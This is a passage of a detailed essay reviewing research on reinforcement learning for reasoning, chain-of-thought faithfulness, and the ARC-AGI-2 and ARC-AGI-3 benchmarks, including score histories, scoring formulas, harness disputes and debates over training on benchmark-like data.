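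A second explanation is clipping, GRPO's limit on how much a single update can change the model. With a limit of 1.2 times, clipping removes the benefit of raising a token's probability from 1% to more than 1.2%, but it never restricts increases for a token at 90%, because 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%. Random rewards could then strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen includes writing its mathematics as code. Other researchers calculated that this bias is too small to matter and found gains on models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly makes the model's choices less varied.

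*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested how much the results depend on the model. It trained two versions of an OLMo model, one of which had already received some extra training, on exactly the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The results differed, which luck in assigning the rewards cannot explain.

These findings weaken any claim that rests on a Qwen model's gains on an old benchmark. Many papers on both sides of the pass@*k* dispute test Qwen models on old benchmarks. R1's score on AIME 2025 is safer evidence because the test is newer than the model.

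### Is the chain of thought a record of reasoning?

Subbarao Kambhampati's group also disputed the common inference that the text a model writes before answering shows how it reached the answer. *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues that people assume, without evidence, that longer text reflects greater effort and that readable text reflects sound reasoning.

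*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) tested this by training small networks from scratch on problems paired with steps taken by a conventional solving program. Some networks learned from the correct steps, and others from steps that belonged to unrelated problems. The second group did about as well as the first, and did better on problems unlike the training set. Even the networks trained on correct steps sometimes reached the right solution after writing invalid steps.

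The experiment shows that intermediate text can help a network without meaning what it appears to mean. It is weaker evidence about R1 or o3, which learned from ordinary language before being trained to reason. In the ConceptARC study by Mitchell's group, the grids such models produced usually followed from the rules they stated. Wen and colleagues also found that the share of correct answers with sound reasoning grew steadily during training. But many correct answers on easy training problems still came with flawed reasoning late in the run, which supports Kambhampati's advice not to trust the text as an explanation.

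*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Apple researchers, tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs, and *n* disks take 2^*n* − 1 moves. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size, and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that the models also wrote less at that point. Critics of the paper objected that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution and that the longest Hanoi answers were too long to write out. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that o3, Claude Opus 4 and other models could write a short program that solves the 15-disk version, which takes 32,767 moves, although it calls these tests preliminary. The objection about length holds for 15 disks, but it doesn't explain why R1 was already failing at eight or nine, which take only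 255 and 511 moves. R1 also failed on a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves. The study mostly measured whether models could carry out a procedure by writing out hundreds of steps, which is a different ability from knowing the procedure.

### From small models to the frontier

The evidence on small open models shows fairly consistently that standard reinforcement learning mostly helps a model dependably find answers it used to find only rarely. If training goes on too long, the model loses some of its rare answers. The new answers it gains are mainly at the edge of what it could already do. The critics' fallback position is a good first approximation for these models, but too strong as a general rule.

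Outsiders can't test whether the same holds for the largest commercial systems, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not release the base models behind their reasoning models. DeepSeek's recipe worked poorly on its smallest models and well on large ones, so results at 7 billion parameters may not carry over. The limit that Yue's group found applies to reinforcement learning used alone, and companies can combine it with worked examples from stronger models, as Cai's group did. Yue's group also suggested that longer training, better exploration and practice with tools over many turns might change the result.

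Toby Ord has argued that, at any scale, models learn far less per unit of computation from reinforcement learning than from pretraining. In pretraining, the model receives a correction at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning an 18,000-token answer is marked only right or wrong, which provides at most one bit of information. The first gains were still cheap, as DeepSeek's costs showed. But a company can more easily multiply a small budget than one that already rivals the cost of pretraining, so Ord's argument implies that later gains will be slower.

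Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-1 in early 2026, with no visible slowdown on that benchmark. This doesn't refute Ord, because Google has not disclosed how much computation the training took or how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

ARC also gives some idea of what "already able to produce the answer" means in practice. Greenblatt estimated that GPT-4o would have needed to generate millions of programs per puzzle to get even 70% of the public tasks right. An ordinary language model might in principle have produced the answers that reasoning models now give, but finding them would have taken an impractical number of attempts.

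## March 2025 to September 2026: ARC-AGI-2 from 3% to 95%

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released R1, replacing the puzzles that reasoning models had begun to solve. The new test kept the coloured grids and the two attempts per test grid but used harder rules. Every model scored close to zero on it, and for about eight months critics could point to a test that people passed and machines did not.

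### Puzzles with several rules

Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks take only one or two steps of reasoning, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, describe four ways in which they made the new tasks demand more:

- A task may combine several rules. In one, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, rescales some coloured shapes and fits each into the hole that matches it.
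- A rule may apply repeatedly, with each step depending on the last. The solver can't tell where the fifth object goes without first placing the fourth.
- The context may change the rule. The solver stacks shapes at one side of the grid, but the colour of their outlines decides which side.
- A shape may stand for something else. In one task, a key shows rectangles with different numbers of holes, and each rectangle's colour is the one to use for shapes with that many holes.

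These changes also make blind enumeration much harder. With 100 grid operations and 100 possible cues, there are already a million rules of the form "if the cue is present do A, otherwise do B". ARC Prize also removed every task that any team had solved in the 2020 contest. The program that won that contest scored 17% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set and 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2's.

Chollet and colleagues started work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021, so they did not invent it in response to o3. But ARC Prize (2025) said the new version included new tasks designed to challenge reasoning systems, based on a study of where those systems failed. The low opening scores therefore partly reflect how ARC Prize chose the tasks.

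The new grids also tend to be larger and contain more objects. Bober-Irizar had found that language models lose accuracy on large grids even when the rule stays the same, so some of the added difficulty for machines may have had little to do with reasoning.

### What the human scores mean

ARC Prize tested the tasks on 407 people in 90-minute sessions, paying them $115 to $150 to attend and $5 for each task they solved. It then published two easily confused human scores, 60% for the average participant and 100% for a "human panel".

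Bouchard at first thought the panel meant any two people working together. Greg Colbourn replied on the same forum page that this couldn't be right. If two average people pooled their answers and their mistakes were independent, they would solve about 84% of the tasks, and fewer if they tended to fail the same ones. The 100% means only that at least two people solved each task, out of the two to ten who tried it. ARC Prize dropped tasks that failed this requirement, so the figure was bound to be 100%. It shows that every task is solvable, but no person or pair scored 100%.

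The 60% may understate what people can do. Chollet and colleagues counted an attempt whenever someone viewed a task for more than five seconds, and being paid $5 per solved task gave people a reason to skip the slow ones. Other ways of counting give success rates of 62% to 75%. Participants' jobs and their experience with mathematics or programming made no clear difference.

People also needed much longer. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an average of about 300 seconds per task, against 30 for the first version. The original study reported 2.7 minutes, but about a third of the tasks it tested had more than one test grid, which may explain part of the difference. One commenter on Bouchard's post, who has an Oxford doctorate, could not solve the task with the holes in a few minutes. Bouchard then tried it and missed one of its rules too.

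### The opening scores

In April 2025 ARC Prize tested the released version of o3, which had solved 53% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks at medium effort. It solved 2.9% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, at $2.52 per task, and its score in the May table was 3.0%. Chollet and colleagues treat any score under 5% as noise. For example, o3-mini scored 0.0% in the March table and 3.0% in May.

In December Chollet had forecast that o3 would score under 30%. In March ARC Prize refined this to about 4% for o3-preview's lower setting and perhaps 15 to 20% for the upper one, based on old tasks carried over into the new set. OpenAI never released that model, so nobody tested these estimates. The released o3 at high effort was little help in checking them, because it answered only 15 of the 120 tasks and got about one right. The forecast was probably correct, but it covered only one system and didn't address how quickly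 its successors would improve.

ARC Prize headed its April analysis "AGI remains unsolved" and repeated that new ideas were needed. On its page about the benchmark, it wrote that "log-linear scaling is insufficient to beat ARC-AGI-2". Log-linear scaling means steady gains from each doubling of computation, as in OpenAI's o1 chart.

Bouchard called o3's result clear evidence that the best models had "far less than human-level general intelligence", and thought it conclusively answered the economist Tyler Cowen, who had declared o3 to be AGI. Bouchard also recommended the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard as the best benchmark of progress toward AGI, and said it would not be surprising if the top score was still below 60% on 1 January 2026.

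The developer who writes as mvakde argued more specifically, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, that reasoning models had learned to solve ARC-AGI-1 puzzles rather than to reason in general. If training had given them a general ability to reason, the models that did well on ARC-AGI-1 should also have done well on ARC-AGI-2, but they all scored close to zero.

The human averages give this argument some support. In ARC Prize's launch table, people averaged 64% on the first version and 60% on the second, only slightly lower. But they kept their scores up on the second version by spending perhaps ten times as long on each task, so it was harder for them too.

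The number of rules alone doesn't easily explain the size of o3's fall either. A model that finds one rule 53% of the time would find two independent rules 28% of the time and three 15% of the time. o3 scored 3%, far below both figures. This calculation is rough because the rules interact, some tasks involve many steps, and the grids are bigger, but it is consistent with ARC Prize's view that models of this generation were especially weak at combining rules.

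### From 3% to 95%

| System | Date | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | May 2025 | 3.0% | $2.52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 31.1% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | December 2025 | 54% | $31 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 84.6% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | early 2026 | 77.1% | $0.96 |
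| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% | – |

Astra's score comes from OpenAI's own table and would mean 114 tasks solved on a set of 120. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November 2026, which would be one more task. The test can therefore no longer rank the strongest models, though it still separates weaker ones. Reflection's Beam 1.0 solved 74% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks in October 2026 and 23.5% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

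Bouchard's guess about the new year was correct, as the best verified score was 54%. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported 75% by Christmas, but that was on the public tasks. Within nine months the leading systems had passed 90%. Chollet had expected a smart person to score about 95%, although ARC Prize never tested any one person on a whole evaluation set.

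ARC Prize's remark about log-linear scaling held up better than one might expect. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46 points more than Gemini 3 Pro at nearly the same cost per task. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that the two models also used about the same number of tokens on a broader set of tests, and attributes the newer model's gains more to a better model than to extra computation when answering. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google needed a new idea or more of the same training.

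The price also undermines ARC Prize's claim that new methods were needed to bring AI efficiency into line with human performance. ARC Prize reported paying people $17 per task and estimated that the true minimum was closer to $2 to $5. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above the human average for less than a dollar per task.

As the scores rose, some sceptics changed which human figure they emphasised. In May 2025 Bouchard's headline used the average human score of 60%. In January 2026, when the best system was six points short of that, Bouchard said the lower figure had been chosen "to go easy on the LLMs" and pointed to the human panel's score of 100%. Colbourn replied that a fair comparison with the panel would have to pool the answers of many AI systems too.

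By then Bouchard also doubted that benchmarks could be trusted when companies cared so much about them, and suggested measuring useful work instead. The worry is reasonable, but it applied equally to the leaderboard Bouchard had recommended eight months earlier. Bouchard had said from the start that failing the test would rule out AGI but passing it would not establish AGI. That position is consistent, though it means a high score could never be strong evidence of AGI.

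### Propose, check, revise

Mike Knoop called 2025 the "year of the refinement loop". In a refinement loop, a system proposes a solution, gets feedback on it, and uses the errors found to make a better one.

In the task where shapes stack up at one side of the grid, a language model might first write a program that moves everything to the left. The program reproduces one demonstration but fails on another, where the shapes belong on the right. The software around the model sends back the failed grid, and the model compares the two demonstrations, finds that the outline colour differs, and adds a condition based on it. This repeats until the program reproduces every demonstration. Greenblatt's repair step with GPT-4o had used a single round of this process.

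Entrants in ARC Prize's 2025 competition built several versions. Jeremy Berman's system evolved its solutions as plain English instructions, while Eric Pang's wrote Python and saved useful pieces of code for later tasks. The startup Poetiq ran Gemini 3 Pro in a loop, which raised its score from 31% to 54% at 38 times the cost.

Because the underlying model did not change, Poetiq's additional 23 points can't have come from extra training on ARC puzzles. They came from work done during the test, the sort of adaptation Chollet had said language models lacked. But people had designed the loop for ARC, and a few months later Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Poetiq's score without such a loop, at a thirtieth of the price. ARC Prize had predicted that companies would build such improvements into their models, but Google has not said whether it did so with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

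Land (2026) reports that repeating the refinement loop made his system's hypotheses more alike and lowered its accuracy. This makes sense if a model keeps patching its first idea when it should drop it. His solver reached 72.9% on the semi-private tasks at $39 per task, the highest verified score at the time. His method could also pick out a correct answer that only a minority of attempts had produced, which a simple majority vote would miss.

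*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) applies the term very broadly, to program evolution, fine-tuning a network on each puzzle, and long chains of thought with feedback from a checker. The term helps explain these methods, but it is hard to test as a claim about what drives progress toward AGI, because almost everything that worked on ARC in 2025 fits it.

### Small solvers and what people made of them

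Results in the competition differed from those on the commercial leaderboard. Each entry now had four graphics processors and a budget of about $50 for 240 tasks, or some 20 cents per task. The grand prize, now $700,000, still required a score of 85%. None of the 1,455 teams came close.

NVARC, a team from the chip maker Nvidia, won with 24%. It generated large numbers of artificial puzzles, trained a language model with four billion parameters on them, and applied test-time training to each new puzzle. The method built on a 2024 entry that had scored about 3% on the new tasks.

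Both sides could cite this result as support. Fine-tuning during the test is a form of adaptation, which Chollet had recommended. But practising on artificial puzzles prepares a model for the test in advance, which his design was supposed to prevent. The winning method's heavy reliance on these puzzles also doesn't fit well with Nvidia's claim, in a post about the contest, that ARC tasks "can't be solved through scale, memorization, or pattern scraping".

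The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, won the best paper prize. It has seven million parameters, several hundred times fewer than NVARC's language model. It starts with a draft of the answer and a set of internal notes, updates the notes several times, uses them to correct the draft, and repeats this process up to 16 times. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC was even smaller, with 76,000 parameters and no training before the test. It looks for the shortest description of a single puzzle, on the principle that a short description has probably captured the rule. It scored at least 20% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

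ARC Prize presented these networks as an early success for a new kind of training, and they show that a system can solve many ARC-AGI-1 tasks without training on internet text. It is less clear that recursion deserves the credit. mvakde took an ordinary small transformer with no recursion, the kind of network behind language models, and trained it for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The training cost 67 cents, and the model scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1's public tasks and 7% on ARC-AGI-2's, practically the same as the Tiny Recursive Model. mvakde also objected that the count of seven million for the Tiny Recursive Model leaves out more than 100 million other trained numbers, which it uses to represent individual tasks.

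mvakde then removed parts of the small transformer to see what mattered. When it received each cell's position as a place in one long sequence, and not in terms of rows and columns, its score fell from 44% to 24%. This agrees well with Bober-Irizar's argument that much of the trouble machines have with ARC lies in reading the grid.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, December 2026) took the opposite approach with AlexNot, a solver with no neural network. AlexNot searches for short programs that reproduce the demonstrations, guided by hand-written detectors for features such as objects and symmetry. It repeatedly modifies the most promising programs and keeps several rival explanations. It solved 13.3% of the public evaluation tasks, using about 30 seconds of CPU time and costing $0.000035 per task.

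Case and Danger compare this with the top three scores of 2025, but those came from private tasks, while this one came from public tasks that developers can study as they build. A better comparison is between the 31.5% that AlexNot and NVARC together reached on the contest leaderboard and the 24% that NVARC alone had scored on the private set. The two sets differ, so the gain is approximate, but ARC Prize had matched them closely for difficulty. The gain suggests that the symbolic program solved tasks that the neural one missed.

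People who favour neurosymbolic AI can reasonably cite that combination. Case and Danger do, but they say plainly that they don't want a return to purely symbolic systems. ARC Prize had made the ARC-AGI-2 tasks resistant to blind enumeration, but AlexNot shows that a well-guided program search could still solve a fair number of them on a cheap processor.

### Practising for an unseen test

Part of ARC Prize's evidence that companies had trained models on ARC material was that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' colour code unprompted. The model wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

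The public puzzles and the code for displaying them were easy to find online, so the colour code alone does not show whether Google meant to train on them.

ARC Prize described a problem that Chollet and colleagues call knowledge overfitting. It is subtler than the usual kind of contamination, and ARC Prize did not accuse Google of training on the test answers. A company can have a model invent and solve ARC-like tasks, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, a hidden task may closely resemble several that the model has practised, so the model needs little adaptation to solve it despite never having seen it.

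One improvement in ARC-AGI-2 may have made this easier. ARC Prize had matched the public and private evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point. This made scores on the sets comparable, but it also made the public tasks an excellent guide to the private ones. By 2026 ARC Prize had concluded that future private sets should differ from anything the public can see.

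mvakde went further and attributed the rise in scores mainly to post-training, probably on large amounts of artificial ARC data. The evidence was that base models, which have had only pretraining, were still stuck in single digits. But this would also be true if post-training had taught the models to reason more generally, so it can't tell the two explanations apart.

Several findings suggest that practice does not explain the whole rise. Poetiq's loop added 23 points to a model whose training was already finished. NVARC trained heavily on artificial puzzles and scored 24%, so such training is not enough by itself, at least for a small model with a small budget. Land's solver scored 76% on the public tasks and 73% on the semi-private ones, a smaller gap than we would expect if its models had simply memorized published answers. But the small gap doesn't rule out knowledge overfitting, which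 would raise both scores together.

Models also improved in this period at mathematics, competitive programming and everyday software work. Companies train for those tasks too, but practice on coloured grids is unlikely to have made models better at software work. The foundation wrote in *ARC-AGI-3* that modern models "excel at reasoning" and that progress on ARC-AGI-2 corroborated this. It added that their reasoning was still limited to fields where they had enough knowledge and a computer could check the answers.

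Chollet and colleagues admit that they can't measure how much knowledge overfitting contributed or tell whether it was deliberate. When Mitchell's group replaced the digits with unfamiliar symbols, GPT-5.2's score on ARC-AGI-2 fell, which suggests that familiarity with the format had helped. Most plausibly, models became better at reasoning and were also well prepared for this kind of puzzle.

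## March to August 2026: ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over its scoring

By early 2026 the best models had passed the average human score on ARC-AGI-2. On 25 March ARC Prize released a third version, a set of 135 small video games without instructions. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the first results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The two figures measure different things, which caused much of the later argument.

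### A game with no instructions

The games have code names such as cd82, because a descriptive name might give away the goal. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action. The available actions vary by game and can include pressing one of five keys, undoing a move and clicking on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

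In cd82, one key rotates a bucket and another dips it in paint, and the player has to recreate a target shown in the top left corner. Players get no instructions and can only learn this by pressing keys and watching what changes. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels require players to combine what they learned earlier.

The models receive each grid as text, with a short prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The prompt also explains that the next turn will include the model's whole reply, so a model can leave itself notes. ARC Prize gave its human testers the same information.

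ARC Prize designed the games to resist simple methods. The winning entry in a 2025 preview contest was a small neural network that predicted which actions would change the picture. It scored 12.58%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* acknowledged that random search could beat some of the games. For the full release, a program pressed keys at random for up to a million steps, and it was not supposed to beat any level after the tutorial.

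Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses 55 others to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for its contest. The private games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones, which makes the public games less useful for practice. Lukas Donkers, one of the game developers, told Push to Talk in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that AI companies could train on the private games if they leaked.

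### How the scoring works

For each level that a model completes, ARC Prize compares the model's number of actions, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)², up to a maximum of 115%

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the example of a level with a baseline of 10 actions. A model that takes 20 has an efficiency of one half, which is squared to give a score of 25%. One that takes 100 scores 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, and a model can think for any length of time between them.

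Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, for a total of 15. A model that finishes all five with twice the human number of actions scores 25% for the game. If it plays equally well but gets stuck after the third level, it scores 25% × 6/15 = 10%. A model that doesn't complete the fourth level can't score more than 6/15, or 40%, however few actions it takes. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

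(The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's paper, applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132% on a level. The accompanying text and the online documentation both give 115%.)

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best first-time player, and scores on each level were capped at 100%. ARC Prize changed both rules on 14 April. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that on at least one level, an early choice could rule out the shortest solution before the player could know, so a very good human run might be partly due to luck. The baseline is now the median player among those who completed the level, or the slower of the two middle players if their number is even. The higher cap lets a player who beats the baseline on most levels make up for one slow level.

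ARC Prize estimated that the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. The original figures below come from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

| Model | Score at launch | Score in the April paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 0.10% |

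Neither change can lower the score of a given playthrough, so GPT-5.4's drop must have another cause, such as rounding or a new run. All these scores are too close to zero to rank the models.

### What 100% means for people

As with ARC-AGI-2, the human score of 100% means only that at least two people finished each game, here out of the ten or so who tried it. It doesn't measure how well a typical person plays. In ARC Prize's data on the public games, players finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did.

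The best-known objections came from an X user called scaling01, whose posts another user copied into a Hacker News discussion titled *ARC-AGI-3*. Scaling01 suggested that a median person might solve 60% of the games and need 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best player. That person would score 0.6 × (1 ÷ 1.5)², or about 27%. The inputs were guesses, and the calculation omits credit for unfinished games, but the objection is sound because ordinary people would score well below 100% under the benchmark's formula.

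Another participant suggested a good remedy, which was to pick a random human playthrough of each game and score them together as if one AI had played them all. This would give an average human score to compare with the models' scores.

Chollet replied in the thread that the baseline was "very achievable". ARC Prize had tested about 500 people, many of them unemployed or underemployed, and not graduate students. One person who believed they had been a tester recalled that the $5 reward for each solved game encouraged testers to finish quickly rather than use fewer actions, which would make the baseline easier to match. But the baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level. If four out of ten people complete a level, the baseline is the third best of the ten.

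### Could the formula explain the near-zero scores?

ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so each completed level earns at least about (1/5)², or 4%. A model that barely finished every level would therefore score about 4% overall. Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, which means it completed at most about an eighth of the levels, counting later levels more heavily as the scoring does. The formula made the scores look worse, but the models were also failing most of the test.

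One commenter complained that a score of 5% could mean either solving very little or solving everything inefficiently. That is true at 5%, because a model could get that score by finishing everything with about four and a half times as many actions as a human, but it isn't true at 0.50%.

The same calculation casts some doubt on Chollet's claim that the action limit "makes basically no difference" to the final score. Four percent is a small loss for a strong model, but it was more than ten times the best score at launch. When ARC Prize stops a model on one level, the model also loses the chance to do better on the next.

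Squaring is defensible if the aim is to measure how efficiently a system learns. It penalises a model for trying everything, and the extra actions would often be a disadvantage outside a game. But the headline figures compared the share of games that at least one person could finish with a measure of the models' efficiency. Comparing completion rates would still have favoured people by a wide margin and been easier to understand.

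### Text, memory and tools

Several people in the Hacker News thread thought the models were failing because of how they had to play. One called human eyesight a "harness" that ARC Prize had denied to the models, which received the grids as text. Chollet joked that he would gladly test robots that came to the testing centre and used a keyboard and screen.

Mikel Bober-Irizar had found that o3 began to struggle when an ARC task's demonstrations contained around 4,096 cells in total. A single frame of ARC-AGI-3 has 4,096 cells, and a model may need to compare dozens of frames. Later models read grids better than o3, but a long game still fills a model's context window.

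The entry that won ARC Prize's first progress prize, for open entries submitted by the end of June, provides some evidence that the format matters. The winning team, Tufa Labs, gave a small open model the board as both a picture and text, along with a tool for zooming in. According to ARC Prize, the team attributed its gains to using images and to better underlying models.

The objection about memory is weaker than the one about tools, because the prompt lets a model pass notes to itself. ARC Prize gives the models no tools, but it accepts that companies may run them on their own servers, where outsiders can't see them. One commenter asked why a Python interpreter should be acceptable there but not in software around the model. Chollet had already argued in the thread that a truly general system could make its own harness and bring in tools if it needed them. That is reasonable as a definition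 of AGI, but a model that can only reply with a game move has nowhere to build a harness or run tools.

The Decoder reports that Chollet also saw only two possible positions: either AGI is possible and will solve these games as ordinary people do, or AI will always need human help with each new task. This leaves out the people objecting, who could believe in AGI and still think that a plain text interface understated what current models could do.

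### The harness disputes

Before launch, ARC Prize paid researchers to build harnesses using three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. A Duke University team let the model write Python code to search its record of past moves and grids. With this harness, the model solved all three games in about as many actions as people needed.

ARC Prize then tried the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% without a harness to 97.1% with Duke's. On bp35 it scored 0% either way. ARC Prize concluded that reading the grids was not what held models back, since a model could score 97.1% through the existing interface. It also concluded from the harness's failure on bp35 that success on games its designers knew did not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

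Both conclusions go too far. The Duke harness let the model process grids with code, so it may have made them easier to read. The Decoder describes tr87 as a known game, but tr87 isn't one of the three that ARC Prize lists as the researchers' targets. If that list is complete, the harness carried over to at least one new game. People also found bp35 much harder than tr87, with two of 14 finishing it compared with six of 12. The results show that the harness worked unevenly, which is a less damaging criticism.

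On launch day, the startup Symbolica announced a score of 36.08% in *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Its system also used Opus 4.6. One copy of the model directed others, which played the games and sent back short summaries so that the directing copy was not overloaded with grids. The system passed 113 of 182 levels, finished seven of the 25 public games, and cost $1,005.

ARC Prize had not verified the score. Symbolica compared it with Opus 4.6's 0.25%, but Opus 4.6's score came from the harder semi-private games, so the comparison made the harness's effect look larger than it was.

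In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, the Hacker News user lairv relayed Symbolica's claim that its harness wasn't specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told people to read the prompts. A former Symbolica developer answered that the underlying software was general, but that any harness has to include instructions on how the model should use its tools for the task. Both descriptions can be right, but Chollet's point matters more here because the test partly measures the ability to work out what kind of game one is playing.

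ARC Prize gave similar reasons for keeping such entries off its main leaderboard. A developer who has seen the public games can build in strategies for them, and the score then partly measures the developer's intelligence. To show how much this can raise a score, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. ARC Prize lists harness results on a separate community leaderboard, where entrants report their own scores.

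This policy is sensible for systems built around the games, but less so for general-purpose software that developers already use for other work. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July, completed every level with Strands' ordinary harness. This is a vendor's own claim, presumably about the public games, which had been online for at least four months. If it holds up, a rule against harnesses made for ARC-AGI-3 would be easier to defend than a rule against all harnesses. ARC Prize expected the best general ideas to end up inside commercial models, and the question came up again in September with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

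### What 160 replays showed

On 1 May, ARC Prize published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which covers 160 replays and reasoning records from two newer models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize staff wrote out a winning strategy for each public game, used AI coding tools to look for the point where a model's reasoning departed from it, and checked the findings by hand. They describe three common kinds of failure.

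The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated the bucket, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never combined the two into a plan to turn the bucket and copy the target, and it scored 0%. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game finished it.

The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as a version of Breakout, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. In other runs, the models mistook games for Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

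Sometimes a model completed a level despite having misread its rules. In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, and it did not complete it. It scored 2.04% for the game because the first of the seven levels carries only 1/28 of the weight.

Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 produced the right theory more often but kept considering others instead of committing to it.

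These failures support the critics better than the near-zero scores do. Fetching a familiar game and applying its rules is close to Chollet's old description of language models as "memorize, fetch, apply". But GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the official test, so ARC Prize had to study a separate run that asked the model to describe its thinking. Kambhampati's group had warned that such text may not show how a model chose its answer. The model's moves are more reliable evidence, and in these games they fit the descriptions well. ARC Prize didn't sort human failures in the same way, so its analysis can't show how many of these mistakes people also make.

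### From 0.5% to 30%

The scores stayed near zero for only about two months after launch.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 (rescored) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | by July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 24 July 2026 | 30.16% |

Opus 4.8's run cost about $10,000, according to an ARC Prize post shared by szatkus1 (2026) in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize noted that the model treated the games as objects and systems, whereas Opus 4.7 had treated them as pictures, but that it still committed to wrong goals.

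Opus 5 scored four times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that it finished five public games no model had beaten. It might have scored higher at its highest effort setting, which ARC Prize had no time to test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* adds that it played four of the five games at or above human level. ARC Prize attributed the rise to stronger logical reasoning. In some games, the model wrote the situation out in algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which the testers hadn't seen a model do.

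In March a commenter in the Hacker News thread had predicted that companies could solve the test with one minor update if they bothered to teach models to play games through text. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and The Decoder thought targeted training was a plausible cause of the gain. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain, and there is no evidence that it trained on the hidden games.

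Guanghan Ning, who runs a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games called Witness, gave a more specific reason for doubt. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with two other models, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thought this was consistent with training on similar games, though he couldn't tell from his test what Anthropic had trained the model on.

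Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that a game with familiar mechanics may not test novelty, and that one poor result on an unusual game could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games while scoring far lower overall. Ning then clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less.

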